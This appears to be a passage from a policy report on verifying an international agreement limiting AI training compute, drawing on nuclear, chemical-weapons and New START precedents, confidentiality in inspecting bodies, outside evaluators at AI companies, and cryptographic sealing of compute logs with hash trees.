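Agreements on high-risk weapons score an average of 13.97 points higher than those on low-risk weapons. Wan and colleagues think politics explains the outliers better than danger does, and conclude that multilateral settings produce weaker verification even when the weapons are equally dangerous. They attribute the high scores to political symmetry, since Washington and Moscow had equal reason and ability to demand rigour from each other.

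The Iran deal does not fit that explanation. It had eight participants, relied on a multilateral agency for inspections, and was not symmetrical. Several of the world's strongest powers imposed unusually close checks on a weaker state in exchange for relief from sanctions. Open Skies is also multilateral, and it has stricter checks than the average agreement on high-risk weapons. Strict checks therefore seem possible with many members if the members want them enough or if one party has little choice. The United States and China have the symmetry that Wan and colleagues describe, but most states bound by a global AI treaty would not.

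The treaties in the comparison also differ in the kind of weapon they cover, not just in the number of parties. The three highest-scoring treaties cover missiles, which inspectors can count. The Biological Weapons Convention covers organisms and equipment that ordinary laboratories also use, which is the difficulty Vaynman and Volpe identified in such technologies. An agreement between only two states to inspect each other's biology laboratories might also have been weak. Much of AI is closer to biology than to missiles in this respect, so a bilateral format would not by itself bring AI checks up to the level of START I.

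Wan and colleagues give a weight of 2.0 each to the number of mechanisms and the depth of access, and 1.5 each to automatic triggers and phase coverage. They give the remaining two variables less weight, arguing that institutional architecture does not directly verify anything. Inspector independence is one of these two, so it can account for at most about 18 percent of a score. Yet independence is the main advantage of an international agency over rivals inspecting each other.

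The choice of weights could change which treaty ranks higher. In an invented example, two treaties are alike except that the first has eight of ten possible mechanisms and uses the rivals' own inspectors, while the second has five of ten and uses only independent inspectors. If mechanisms have a weight of 2 and independence has a weight of 0.5, the first treaty scores higher, by 1.6 points to 1.5. If both have a weight of 1, the second scores higher, by 1.5 to 0.8. The real ranking may be less sensitive to the weights than this example, and Wan and colleagues built an interactive tool that lets readers change them.

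The Antarctic Treaty's low score is a further reason for caution, because the treaty lets observers from the main parties visit any station at any time, a right that would be useful to inspectors in a data centre. The scores also measure what an agreement provides while it operates, not how long it lasts. None of the four highest-scoring agreements is still in force. New START was the last to end, and VCDNP's *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (2026) notes that nothing has replaced it. The Biological Weapons Convention has weak provisions but has been in force since 1975.

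Wan and colleagues expect reporting duties and inspections triggered by agreed events to be more feasible for AI than deep access to systems or training data. This forecast is probably right, but it is weaker as a recommendation, since they also find that verification works best when it prioritises deep access and automatic triggers.

### Why the body has to be able to keep secrets

*Secrets in Global Governance*, by the political scientists Carnegie and Carson, argues that international organisations often help states cooperate by keeping sensitive information secret, rather than by making it public as many people assume. A state may have proof that another is cheating, or that it is innocent itself, but withhold it because publication would let others adapt in ways that hurt it. During the wars in the former Yugoslavia, Germany released drone photographs of mass graves, and Serbian forces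 went back to destroy the evidence. In 1978 the United States had clear signs that Pakistan was misleading it about a secret nuclear programme, but American officials withheld the information even though they knew that publicity would help to stop the programme.

Carnegie and Carson use the term "disclosure dilemma" for cases where disclosing information would both help and harm a state. Disclosure could incriminate a violator or clear the state itself, but it could also let others adapt to what they learn in ways that harm the state (an "adaptation cost"). Removing the sensitive details rarely helps, because others then have little reason to believe the claim. An organisation that can keep secrets can resolve the dilemma by receiving the evidence privately, having its own experts check it against other sources, and publishing only the conclusion. Suppose a state would gain 5 units from proving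 a point and lose 20 if the evidence became public. It will share the evidence with the organisation if it thinks the chance of a leak is below one in four.

Almost half of international organisations have some confidentiality process, by Carnegie and Carson's count. The best evidence that these processes make a difference to arms control comes from the IAEA. *The Disclosure Dilemma* (Carnegie and Carson, 2019) reports that states shared more intelligence with the agency after it improved its protection of such material, and that the number of undeclared nuclear facilities fell. However, the agency made its reforms as the Cold War was ending, and other changes in those years could also have made states more willing to share. Similar patterns at war crimes tribunals and the World Trade Organization strengthen the argument, though the tribunals' reforms also followed the end of the Cold War.

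The IAEA result is difficult to apply to AI because it concerns intelligence that one state supplies about another, while an AI checking body would depend mainly on what the inspected state reveals about itself. Trade disputes in which governments hand over their own companies' secrets are a closer comparison. Those cases are encouraging, but Canada held back much of its evidence in a dispute with Brazil over aircraft subsidies, even though the evidence might have cleared its name, and the secrets of a frontier AI programme are worth more than those of an aircraft factory.

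The other difficulty is espionage. One official told Carnegie and Carson that member states expect a few countries known for cyber espionage to get into some of his organisation's systems. He said the arrangement still worked because it kept the information from everyone else. But those few countries are the ones from which an American or Chinese AI laboratory most needs to protect its information. In the example above, if the chance of a leak to the public were 5 percent but the chance of a leak to the rival were 50 percent, the state would refuse.

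Secrecy also gives power to states with good intelligence services. Carnegie and Carson name only nine countries with strong capabilities, including the United States, China and Russia. These countries can choose what to pass on and about whom, and so steer the inspectors toward their enemies and away from their friends. A small state with a vote on the board has no such influence and can't easily tell when others are using theirs.

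### Iraq and Iran

Protecting a state that informs on another does not protect the state under inspection. The UN Special Commission, which the Security Council created in 1991 to disarm Iraq, shows how far the interests of the two states can diverge. It had few inspectors of its own and borrowed others from governments, along with equipment and intelligence. In early 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the commission's work as cover to eavesdrop on Iraqi military communications. The commission's inspectors had left Iraq in December 1998 and never returned.

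The Security Council replaced the Special Commission with a new inspectorate, which employed its inspectors as UN staff. Canada later praised the new body as professional and impartial. Its record suggests that the breakdown came partly from how the Special Commission recruited and equipped its people, and that a UN inspectorate can do better. The new body relied less on governments, but it still needed their intelligence to know where to look.

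Iran has repeatedly accused the IAEA of letting confidential information reach its enemies. In June 2025 it claimed that the agency had given Israel the names of nuclear scientists who were later murdered. The charge remains unproven. Later that month, after Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, Iran's parliament voted to suspend cooperation with the agency. Other states also worry about leaks. In a working paper for the 2026 review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Group of Non-Aligned States Parties, to which Iran belongs, supported the agency's verification work but stressed that the agency is responsible for keeping safeguards information fully confidential.

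A false accusation of leaking can do almost as much damage as a true one, because it gives a state that wants the inspectors gone a respectable reason to expel them. The agency can hardly disprove the accusation by publishing the information it is supposed to protect, but it can defend itself better if it has reliable records of who opened which file and when.

### Safeguards on staff, storage and retention

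Limits on a checking body usually start with its staff. According to Carnegie and Carson, governments tend to share secrets with a few named, vetted officials, and narrow technical bodies leak less than large ones. An organisation also needs penalties for unauthorised disclosure and some balance of nationalities, so that no single country dominates the team that reads the secret files.

Inspected states also commonly have a right to reject individual inspectors. This right protects them from spies, but they can abuse it. In 2023 Iran barred several of the IAEA's most experienced inspectors, and the agency said this seriously affected its work. An AI treaty could limit the number of rejections each year, or require the state to accept an equally skilled replacement before the original inspector leaves.

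Harack and colleagues consider a much harsher rule for rare disputes that software cannot settle. Human assessors would examine the most sensitive material and then live apart from most of society for a time. To make this more bearable, they could see the secret material early in their term and do less sensitive work while that material became less valuable. It might be difficult to find good engineers who would accept such terms.

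Storage is more routine. Carnegie and Carson describe organisations that grade documents by sensitivity, keep paper in safes and run a separate computer system for secret technical details. The International Monetary Fund classifies sensitive banking documents at three levels. Measures like these should stop most thieves. The official's remark about cyber espionage suggests they may not stop a major intelligence service, so the surest protection is for the checking body to hold less sensitive information.

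Daley therefore wants the checking body to keep its answer but delete the data behind it, so that a rival would have no old records to mine. But doubts often arise later, and by then the body would have nothing to re-examine. One remedy is for the inspected state to keep the full record while the body keeps only a cryptographic commitment to it, which would expose any later change.

Daley also argues that the inspected state should be able to audit the checking body. The state would receive evidence of what the body had collected, kept and passed on, so it would not have to rely on a promise that inspectors would ignore irrelevant secrets. Before the system went into use, a technical group would test how much a rival could learn by asking many small questions and combining the answers with other sources. Daley concedes that some leakage is unavoidable and that nobody has shown such a system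 would work against a hostile state.

An audit of access records also shows the inspected state what the inspectors are interested in. If the 40,000-chip state sees that they have opened the power records for one building five times, it knows where they suspect cheating and may have time to hide the evidence. The parties could delay the audit until an inquiry closes, or let a neutral auditor read the access records first and report only misuse.

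### What outside evaluators can publish at AI companies

Some AI companies now admit outsiders on terms like those of a resident inspector. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the company had given a team from METR employee-like access. The six METR staff have company equipment and a workspace at Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR publishes its findings without an Anthropic veto, as Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) also reports, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. The company says evaluators should own no equity in the firm they assess.

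OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. OpenAI's arrangement involves more organisations, but Anthropic's lets one of them see more. In a treaty, the power to delay could matter more than the power to redact, because if the 40,000-chip state could hold back a finding for two months, it might finish a forbidden run before anyone could object.

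METR's work at Anthropic also shows why an evaluator needs to see the full text even if the public does not. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this statement with the private version of the same report, which put the central estimate just below two and said that a figure above two seemed plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement was accurate, but readers without the private text could not tell how close the figure was to two.

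Redaction rights should therefore apply to what a checking body publishes, not to what it may read. The body can also tell outsiders whether the redacted material was important to its conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, opens by stating that, except where noted, none of the companies had removed anything important to METR's conclusions. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR lists the non-public material it used, including five passages missing from the public version of Anthropic's report, and tries to mark the conclusions that rest on that material.

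A treaty could adopt both practices and forbid any redaction of the verdict (compliant, non-compliant or unresolved). The rival would still have to believe a verdict without seeing all the evidence. In the corporate case, METR's reputation has to make up for this. Between states, the rival would probably need its own experts on the team, which again raises the fear that they will take secrets home. The company arrangements can't show how to solve this, because Anthropic and OpenAI chose evaluators who do not work for a hostile government.

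### What Washington and Beijing say they would accept

The United States is sceptical of international AI bodies. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* of July 2025 criticises many international efforts for promoting burdensome regulation or coming under Chinese influence, and tells officials to counter that influence in international bodies. Kratsios continued that policy in September 2026, when he warned the Security Council against drifting toward global governance. The administration is more open to outside checks at home. Anthropic and other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence that month, voluntarily committing to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. This resembles the national half of the audited-regulator model, but without an international body to check the auditors.

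China's government is friendlier to international institutions. Its *Global AI Governance Initiative* of October 2023 supports discussions within the United Nations on an institution to govern AI, and calls for all countries to have equal rights in AI development and governance. In July 2025 China proposed a world AI cooperation organisation. But the initiative also insists on respect for national sovereignty, and neither it nor the American plan would let foreign inspectors into a laboratory. China gives up little by supporting a UN institution as long as that institution has no power to inspect.

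These positions make a standing agency with inspection powers over both countries unlikely in the near future. A bilateral commission with a small technical staff would conflict less with either government's written positions. It would not place the United States under a global authority, and it would treat China as an equal. Other countries would have reason to complain, since models trained in the two largest AI powers could endanger them too. They could make seeing the commission's verdicts a condition of supplying the chips, machinery or data-centre sites that both programmes depend on.

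The UN Scientific Advisory Board suggests that checks built into computing hardware are especially attractive where states cannot find an auditor they all trust. Such hardware could reduce the number of people who see the records. Someone would still have to inspect the hardware and decide what to do when one side disputed a result.

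## Declaring data and keeping part of it back

Whichever body does the checking starts from the inspected state's declaration of its sites, chips and activities. The state will want to leave some things out, and arms control treaties allow this in several agreed ways, so a state that holds something back is not necessarily cheating. Each of these ways still leaves the other parties with some doubt.

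### What a state would declare

The state would give the address, boundary, owner and power supply of each site. It would list its chips by model and serial number, and record purchases, sales and disposals. It would report every training run above an agreed size, with the dates, the number of chips and the operations performed, and describe its other computing in broad categories. It would file all this when the agreement began, update it at fixed intervals, and report important changes between updates, such as the arrival of several thousand new chips.

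A list of addresses can also be used to choose targets, but states have accepted similar risks before. Baker (2023) points out in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that nearly all states have disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and that the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

Activities are harder to declare convincingly than sites or chips. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) suggest that inspectors could establish the size of a data centre by visiting it, but would probably also need chips that log their own activity to detect a forbidden training run there.

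### Four ways to hold something back

A state can exempt a site from inspection altogether, which protects everything inside, including secrets that nobody thought to list. It also leaves the most doubt about whether the state is complying. If the 40,000-chip state exempted its defence ministry's 10,000 chips, those chips alone could reach the limit of 10²⁶ operations in about 290 days.

A less drastic option is for the state to give a total instead of the details. It might say that the ministry's chips worked for 900,000 chip-days last quarter (a chip-day is one chip working for one day) without saying what they worked on. This hides the ministry's projects and priorities. Wasil and colleagues suggest that inspectors could roughly check such a total against the electricity a site uses. But a correct total can include forbidden work. Those 900,000 chip-days could have gone to thousands of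 small jobs, or to nearly a third of a run that breaks the limit.

Some secrets matter only for a while, so a state may prefer to disclose them late. Delay protects current plans and operations, and the other side eventually gets the full record, but the information may arrive too late to act on. Under nuclear safeguards, for example, states may report certain exports up to 60 days after the end of each quarter. Under the same timetable for AI, a state could start a 90-day run on the first day of a quarter and finish it two months before it had to tell anyone. It is therefore safer to delay reporting a run's results than to delay giving notice that it is starting.

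Managed access lets inspectors enter under agreed limits on where they go, what they see and which instruments they use. This protects secrets near the thing being inspected. Because the inspectors can't be sure what is behind a locked door or under a cover, the better treaties oblige the state to satisfy them in some other way.

### Nuclear safeguards

States without nuclear weapons that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty must accept IAEA safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material. The NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026) reproduces the model agreement of 1972 and the model Additional Protocol of 1997. The Protocol requires broader declarations and gives inspectors access to more places. The agency's members adopted it after discovering Iraq's secret weapons programme. According to Baker, the older system concentrated on declared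 facilities and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones, while the newer one had no known major failure as of 2023.

Under the 1972 model, each state keeps accounts of its uranium and plutonium, and the agency checks them with its own measurements. The agency then states how much material is unaccounted for and how accurate that figure is. A checking body could keep similar accounts of chip time. Over 90 days, 40,000 chips provide 3.6 million chip-days, of which the declared run used 2.7 million and the ministry used 900,000. At the declared speed, about 194,000 more chip-days would have brought the run to the limit, so the body cannot rule out a violation if more than about 5 percent of the state's chip-days are unaccounted for.

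Such accounts work for computing time because nobody can use the same chip-day twice, but they don't work for software. When uranium leaves a store, the store holds less of it, but a developer can copy a model's weights to another site and still have the original. An inventory of weights would therefore look complete even if copies existed elsewhere.

The 1972 model also allows the agency to ask only for the minimum information it needs. If a state considers a plant's design particularly sensitive, inspectors study the drawings on the state's premises, and the state keeps them available for another look. An AI checking body could read training logs on the same terms if it used sealed declarations to tell whether anyone had altered the logs between visits.

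One provision of the 1972 model fits the defence ministry's chips closely. It lets a state withdraw nuclear material from safeguards for military uses other than explosives, such as submarine reactors. The state promises not to make weapons with the material and agrees with the agency when safeguards will stop and resume. It reports the total quantity and composition of the material, but need not reveal anything classified about its use. For the ministry, this would mean declaring how many chips it has, of what type and for how long, and promising not to use them for a forbidden run. But a forbidden training run leaves no mark on a chip comparable to the changes in used reactor fuel, which inspectors can measure later.

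A small exemption is much easier to accept. IAEA rules from the 1960s let a state exempt up to one kilogram of plutonium or highly enriched uranium in total, which is too little for a bomb. By the same reasoning, the 40,000-chip state could exempt 2,000 chips. Even if all 2,000 had been added to the declared run, the run would have reached about 9.95 × 10²⁵ operations, just under the limit.

The Additional Protocol makes more use of totals. A state reports the current output of its uranium mines as a national figure, and gives the figure for a single mine only if the agency asks. It lists each place that holds more than ten tonnes of certain unprocessed uranium, but may report holdings of between one and ten tonnes as a single total. An AI agreement could likewise have states list large clusters individually and give one figure for medium-sized ones, and the inspecting body would have the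 right to ask for details. The threshold would have to be low if developers learned to train one model efficiently across many small sites.

Inspectors normally give 24 hours' notice of a visit under the Protocol, or as little as two hours if they are already inspecting the site. They are not allowed to check every declaration systematically, so they choose some places to visit and go to others to resolve a question. The state can ask for managed access to protect commercial secrets or information that would help others build weapons, but the agency must still be able to obtain credible assurance that the place contains no undeclared nuclear material or activities. An AI agreement could use almost the same wording for undeclared training.

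### The American exclusion

The United States accepted the IAEA's Additional Protocol with a large exception, which the State Department explains in its article-by-article analysis, *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* (2002). The United States may exclude any activity, place or information of "direct national security significance", and it alone decides what qualifies. It declares only unclassified activities that it has already decided it can let inspectors verify. The analysis says that the United States will have undeclared nuclear material and activities, some at civilian sites, and that the IAEA accepts this.

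Even where the United States admits inspectors, it can remove papers, cover equipment, switch off displays and restrict instruments. In exceptional cases, it can admit only individual inspectors to part of a site. It also planned to bar environmental sampling at current and former nuclear weapons production sites, because the samples might reveal something about the weapons work.

These terms did little harm to nuclear safeguards because the United States openly has nuclear weapons and was not legally required to accept inspections. It volunteered partly to reassure countries such as Germany and Japan that inspections would not put their industries at a disadvantage. The agency could also use American sites to develop better methods for inspecting other countries.

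If an agreement limiting American and Chinese training runs let each government exclude whatever it considered important to national security, each could hide the computing that most worried its rival. The exclusion would also be hard to reconcile with equal rights if only the leading AI powers had it. A workable version would at least require a state to name each excluded site and declare the total number of chips there. It might also cap the number of chips that any state could exclude.

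### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention requires its members to declare and destroy their chemical weapons. Its *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, as reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, requires each state to declare the total quantity of each chemical and to provide the coordinates, a diagram showing the bunkers and a detailed inventory for each store. A state can more easily reveal this much about weapons it is about to destroy. The 40,000-chip state intends to keep its chips, so an equally detailed declaration would stay useful to an enemy for years.

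The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks the declarations. Under its *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, a state may mark anything it supplies as confidential, but the OPCW still routinely gives other members the declarations they need to be sure that everyone is complying. For AI, states could tolerate this sharing of chip totals but not of training logs.

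OPCW inspectors may not record information they come across by chance that has nothing to do with compliance. Photographs and plans needed only for inspecting one facility can stay locked up there. As far as possible, the OPCW also stores data in a form that does not directly identify the facility. That would protect an ordinary chemical plant better than a frontier AI site, because few places have 30,000 advanced chips and a rival could guess which one the data described.

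When the OPCW decides how confidential a document is, it considers the harm disclosure could do and any advantage it could give a particular person or state, according to its *Confidentiality Supplement* (2008). The second test suits AI well, because a record of how a cluster's chips communicate might be of no use to most governments but save a rival's engineers months of work.

If an employee leaks a secret, the director-general can impose penalties and, in serious cases, waive the employee's legal immunity. The organisation itself is not liable. A chemical company might accept that risk, but an AI developer could lose the weights of a model that cost billions of dollars. The developer would probably want its own government to promise compensation before letting inspectors in.

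### Challenge inspections

Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can request a challenge inspection of a site in another member state, whether or not that state has declared the site. The *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, describes the procedure. The inspected state learns the location at least 12 hours before the team reaches the country, and the two sides then negotiate the perimeter. The state must let the team inside within 108 hours of the team's arrival. Meanwhile, inspectors can watch the exits and check departing vehicles.

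This timetable suits chips better than software. A lorry carrying thousands of chips would probably attract attention at the gate, but the operator could delete logs or move a model over a network within hours. An AI agreement would therefore need an immediate ban on deleting records, and perhaps some monitoring of network traffic. That monitoring could expose the business of every customer using the site.

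Inside the perimeter, the state may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and restrict chemical analysis to whether certain listed substances are present. The limit on analysis carries over well to data centres, where inspectors could run a test that reports only whether a server took part in the declared run, instead of reading everything on it. But the state may also log off computers and turn off data displays, which hides unrelated information at a chemical plant but could hide what the inspectors came to check at a data centre.

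The state can also ask inspectors to choose a given number of buildings, or parts of a sensitive building, at random. Suppose the ministry's 10,000 chips are in 1,250 servers of eight chips each, and that 2,150 of the chips secretly joined the declared run. They would occupy about 269 servers, or 21.5 percent of the total. If inspectors examined 20 servers chosen at random, the chance of missing every one of the 269 would be about

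(1 − 0.215)²⁰ ≈ 0.008

or less than 1 percent, and more than 98 percent of the ministry's servers would stay closed. This assumes that a server's records show reliably what it did during the run. Chemicals tend to leave residues, but a server may retain only the records that its operator chooses to keep.

If the state gives less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to resolve the suspicion in some other way. It may take measures to protect national security, but may not use them to conceal a violation. These rules look balanced, but they have had little practical testing. BIS, the US Commerce Department bureau that escorts OPCW inspectors, says in an undated guide that no challenge inspection had yet taken place anywhere.

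### What American law adds

A government can accept inspections in a treaty and then narrow them in its own law. The U.S. Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse* allows OPCW inspectors to examine anything on site that bears on compliance, but it excludes financial, pricing, personnel, patent and research data, among other things, unless the Chemical Weapons Convention requires their inspection. If Congress copied this list into a law on AI inspections, the exclusion for research data could cover most of the records that inspectors wanted, including training logs and code. The AI agreement would therefore have to name the records that inspectors may see.

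The law also forbids sending samples collected in the United States to a laboratory abroad. This protects American companies, but it means that foreign governments must trust an analysis done there. A similar ban makes more sense for AI, because a copied file can be examined indefinitely, whereas a small chemical sample gets used up. The checking body would have to run its tests where the data is kept, using equipment that both sides trusted.

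An FBI agent must accompany most inspection teams, but staff from the federal environmental and workplace safety agencies are barred from joining them. This ban reassures companies that regulators won't use a treaty inspection to look for unrelated offences. AI developers might want the same assurance about tax or copyright officials.

If a site refuses to consent to a challenge inspection, the government must first obtain a criminal search warrant, which requires probable cause. Another section of the U.S. Code lets the president deny any inspection that might threaten national security. This power goes further than the Convention's text, which lets a state manage access to a site but still requires it to provide some. Other governments can reasonably question an American promise of access that the president can withdraw.

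Data centres complicate consent further. For a chemical inspection, American officials seek consent from the owner, operator or occupant of the premises, or from whoever is in charge there. A cloud company rents its machines to many customers, some of them foreign, whose data can be on the same servers as a training run. The company can let inspectors into the building but may have no right to show them its customers' files. An AI agreement would need either to settle in advance whether customers must consent or to limit inspectors to records that do not reveal any customer's data.

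### New START

New START limited American and Russian long-range nuclear forces from 2011. The U.S. Department of Defense's *New START Treaty* lists its main limits as 700 deployed missiles and bombers, 1,550 deployed warheads, and 800 launchers and bombers, whether deployed or not. Each side could choose its own mix of forces, according to the official analysis in the U.S. Senate's *Treaty with Russia on Measures for Further Reduction and Limitation* (2010). The limit of 800 restricted how many launchers either side could keep in reserve and deploy quickly if the treaty collapsed. An AI agreement would likewise need to count chips in warehouses, because a state could quickly put them to use if the agreement collapsed.

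The two countries exchanged a complete database every six months. Between exchanges they notified each other when they moved, converted or eliminated weapons, and when they launched missiles. Each could make ten inspections a year at bases with deployed weapons and eight at other declared or formerly declared sites. These quotas limited how much inspectors could learn, but they also left each side unsure which of its sites the other would inspect.

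The treaty counted each warhead mounted on a deployed missile toward the limit of 1,550, but it counted each nuclear-armed bomber as one warhead. A similar rule could keep a developer's efficiency secret. The parties could assume that all chips reach 50 percent of their maximum speed, whatever their true speed. The 30,000 chips could then train for only 77 days before reaching the limit, so the state would lose 13 days of its planned run. The rule would be safe only if no developer exceeded 50 percent.

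The treaty also required each side to exhibit new types of weapon so that inspectors would recognise them. States could do the same with new AI chips, and measure their speed together before adding them to the declarations. But a database exchanged every six months would be much too slow for AI. Missile forces change over years, whereas the 40,000-chip state could start and finish its run between two exchanges, so verification would have to rely mainly on its notifications.

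In February 2021 the two governments extended the treaty for five years, the maximum it allowed (Congressional Research Service, *The New START Treaty*, 2022). By then the pandemic had halted inspections, and they never resumed. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation. It promised to respect the numerical limits but would no longer take part in inspections or data exchanges, and the United States began withholding data in response. Each side could still watch the other's bases by satellite. A state that lost access to a rival's AI records would have much less other evidence, because satellite images can't show what a data centre is computing.

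The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two countries without a bilateral limit on these weapons for the first time in decades. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported informal understanding to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. In late September the Kremlin was still complaining that talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*). In November the American, Russian and Chinese leaders agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to a report for the Russian state outlet Sputnik (Blinova, 2026, *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*). That agreement still falls far short of resuming data exchanges.

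An AI agreement could require a state to give several months' notice before suspending inspections and to preserve its records during that time. These rules would not stop a determined government, but they would give its rivals some warning.

### A declaration for the 40,000-chip state

The state could combine these methods in a declaration to the checking body. In this version the ministry's chips are in a separate building, and the state rents out its civilian chips when it has no large run under way.

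| Subject | States openly | States as a total | Withholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites | Address and boundary of every data centre | Power capacity of the ministry's building | Layout of the ministry's building |
| Chips | Model, serial number and location of 30,000 civilian chips | 10,000 ministry chips, by model | Which ministry teams use them |
| Largest run | Dates, 30,000 chips, 9.3 × 10²⁵ operations | Average speed, 40 percent of maximum | Code, training data and weights |
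| Ministry's computing | That none of its chips joined the run | 900,000 chip-days in the same 90 days | Purposes, programs and results |
| Cloud customers | That the state rents out civilian chips | Chip-days rented each quarter | Customers' names and data |

The checking body could test the first two rows with purchase records and visits, and look separately for sites that the state left out. The ministry's computing is the weakest entry, because its total of 900,000 chip-days would be the same whether the chips had analysed photographs or worked on the forbidden part of a larger run. The state should therefore offer managed access to a random sample of the ministry's servers, with a test that reveals only whether they were used for that forbidden part.

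The state could declare different entries at different times. It might announce a large run before it starts, report the operations within days of the finish, and report the ministry's chip-days three months later. By then the figure would reveal less about current military work, but the delay would also postpone any challenge to it.

The declaration should also include the last column. The Additional Protocol lets a state tell the IAEA in advance where it may want managed access. If the 40,000-chip state does this for the ministry's building, the parties can agree on other evidence before the inspection. If the inspectors first learn of the restriction when they arrive, they are more likely to suspect that the state is hiding a violation.

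## Sealing records so that they can be tested later

The defence ministry's computing is the weakest entry in the 40,000-chip state's declaration. Inspectors might question that entry months after the training run ended, by which time the ministry could have rewritten its logs. To remove that suspicion, the ministry can send the checking body a cryptographic commitment to each day's logs, which would expose any later change. Sending a daily copy of the logs would also work, but they contain the secrets the ministry wants to keep.

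### How a seal works

Suppose the ministry writes one record a day for each of its 1,250 servers, stating, for example, that server 412 took no part in the declared run on day 37. The ministry puts each record through a hash function, a public calculation that turns a text of any length into a code of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, an American standard, produces a hash of 256 bits, or 64 letters and digits. The same text always gives the same hash, and changing one letter gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to work back from a hash to the text, or to find two texts with the same hash, which would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts by trial and error. The ministry therefore can't write a new record later that fits the old hash.

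A hash hides a text only if outsiders can't guess the text. The record for server 412 has few plausible versions, so a rival could hash each one and look for a match. To prevent this, the ministry adds a long random number to each record before hashing it. A rival would then have to guess the number as well, which is infeasible if it is 128 bits long.

The ministry now has 1,250 hashes for the day, which it combines into one. It joins the first two end to end and hashes the result, does the same with the next two, and so on. It then pairs up the new hashes and repeats the process until a single hash remains. Cryptographers call this structure a hash tree, or Merkle tree. For four records it looks like this:

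top = H( H(h₁ ‖ h₂) ‖ H(h₃ ‖ h₄) )

Here H is the hash function, ‖ means joining two values end to end, and h₁ is the hash of the first record with its random number. If anyone alters a record, its hash changes, and so does every hash above it, including the top one. With 1,250 records, the ministry needs eleven rounds of pairing.

The ministry signs the top hash and sends it to the checking body, which records when it arrived. The signature stops the ministry from later denying that it sent the hash. The checking body can also send the ministry a new random number each morning to include in that day's records, which shows that the ministry did not prepare the seal before receiving the number. If each day's seal also covers the previous day's seal, the ministry can't replace one day's records without changing every later seal.

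Months later, the checking body asks for server 412's record from day 37. The ministry hands over the record, its random number and eleven other hashes, one for each round of pairing. The checking body uses these to recalculate the top hash and compares it with the one it received on day 37. In the four-record example, the ministry would open the fourth record by handing over the record, its random number, h₃ and H(h₁ ‖ h₂). The extra hashes reveal nothing about the other records.

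A match proves that nobody has altered the record since day 37, but not that the record was true when the ministry sealed it. If server 412 spent the day on a forbidden run and the ministry sealed a false record of it, that record will still match. But the ministry can no longer change the record without breaking the match, and it had to decide what to falsify before it knew which records the checking body would open or what other evidence might turn up.

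### Sealed declarations for nuclear weapons

Arms control researchers developed this idea because states were reluctant to declare their weapons. In 1990 the physicist Richard Garwin proposed using commitments to declare NATO and Soviet forces in Europe. Glaser and Philippe applied the idea to warhead stocks in *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification* (2017). Philippe, Glaser and Felten worked out a version for North Korea in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (2019).

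The United States had wanted North Korea to declare its nuclear sites, weapons and materials in detail near the start of any disarmament process. If the talks then collapsed, the United States would still have a list of targets. Under the escrow that Philippe and colleagues propose, North Korea would instead seal a complete declaration, hand over only the top hash, and open one site at a time as the talks progressed.

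The proposal divides North Korea into a grid of 151,200 points and gives each point its own entry in the tree. Only 100 to 200 sites are expected, so nearly all the entries would contain a sealed statement that nothing is there. Outsiders can't tell which entries describe real sites, or count the sites. If the United States suspected a particular location, it would name the coordinates and North Korea would open that entry alone. If the entry showed a declared site, inspectors could visit it later, when its turn came. If not, they would have to visit and look for forbidden activity. A record can also have layers, so that a state can reveal the type of site long before the number of warheads there.

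The escrow relies on inspections to establish that the declaration is true and complete. Confidence grows with each successful visit, and faster if the inspectors choose the sites at random. Philippe and colleagues expect that North Korea might prefer to choose the order, perhaps starting with sites already known. Accurate records of those sites would provide little evidence that the other records are honest.

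Patton and Podvig (2025), in *Verification Without a Treaty*, show how a state could use random numbers to choose which sealed records to test. Their imaginary state has 300 missile silos and promises to put missiles in no more than 100 of them. It publishes a hash for each of the 200 empty silos. Every six months, a public random number determines which of these silos the state opens for commercial satellites to photograph. Patton and Podvig suggest using a service run by the University of Chile, which draws its numbers partly from earthquake signals and Santiago's public transport.

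They open two entries each time in case the state has listed the same silo twice, but this is a weak safeguard. If the state secretly deployed 150 missiles, leaving only 150 silos empty, it could fill its list of 200 by entering fifty of them twice. Two entries drawn at random would then reveal a duplicate only about 0.25 percent of the time (50 of 19,900 possible pairs). Patton and Podvig acknowledge that the chance is small.

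Philippe and colleagues' grid avoids this problem by giving each location exactly one place in the tree. The ministry's records should follow the same rule, with one place for each server on each day, so that the ministry can't fill a gap in its accounts by listing an innocent server twice. The rule has a drawback for silos, because a random choice among all 300 would land on a loaded silo about a third of the time and reveal where a missile is.

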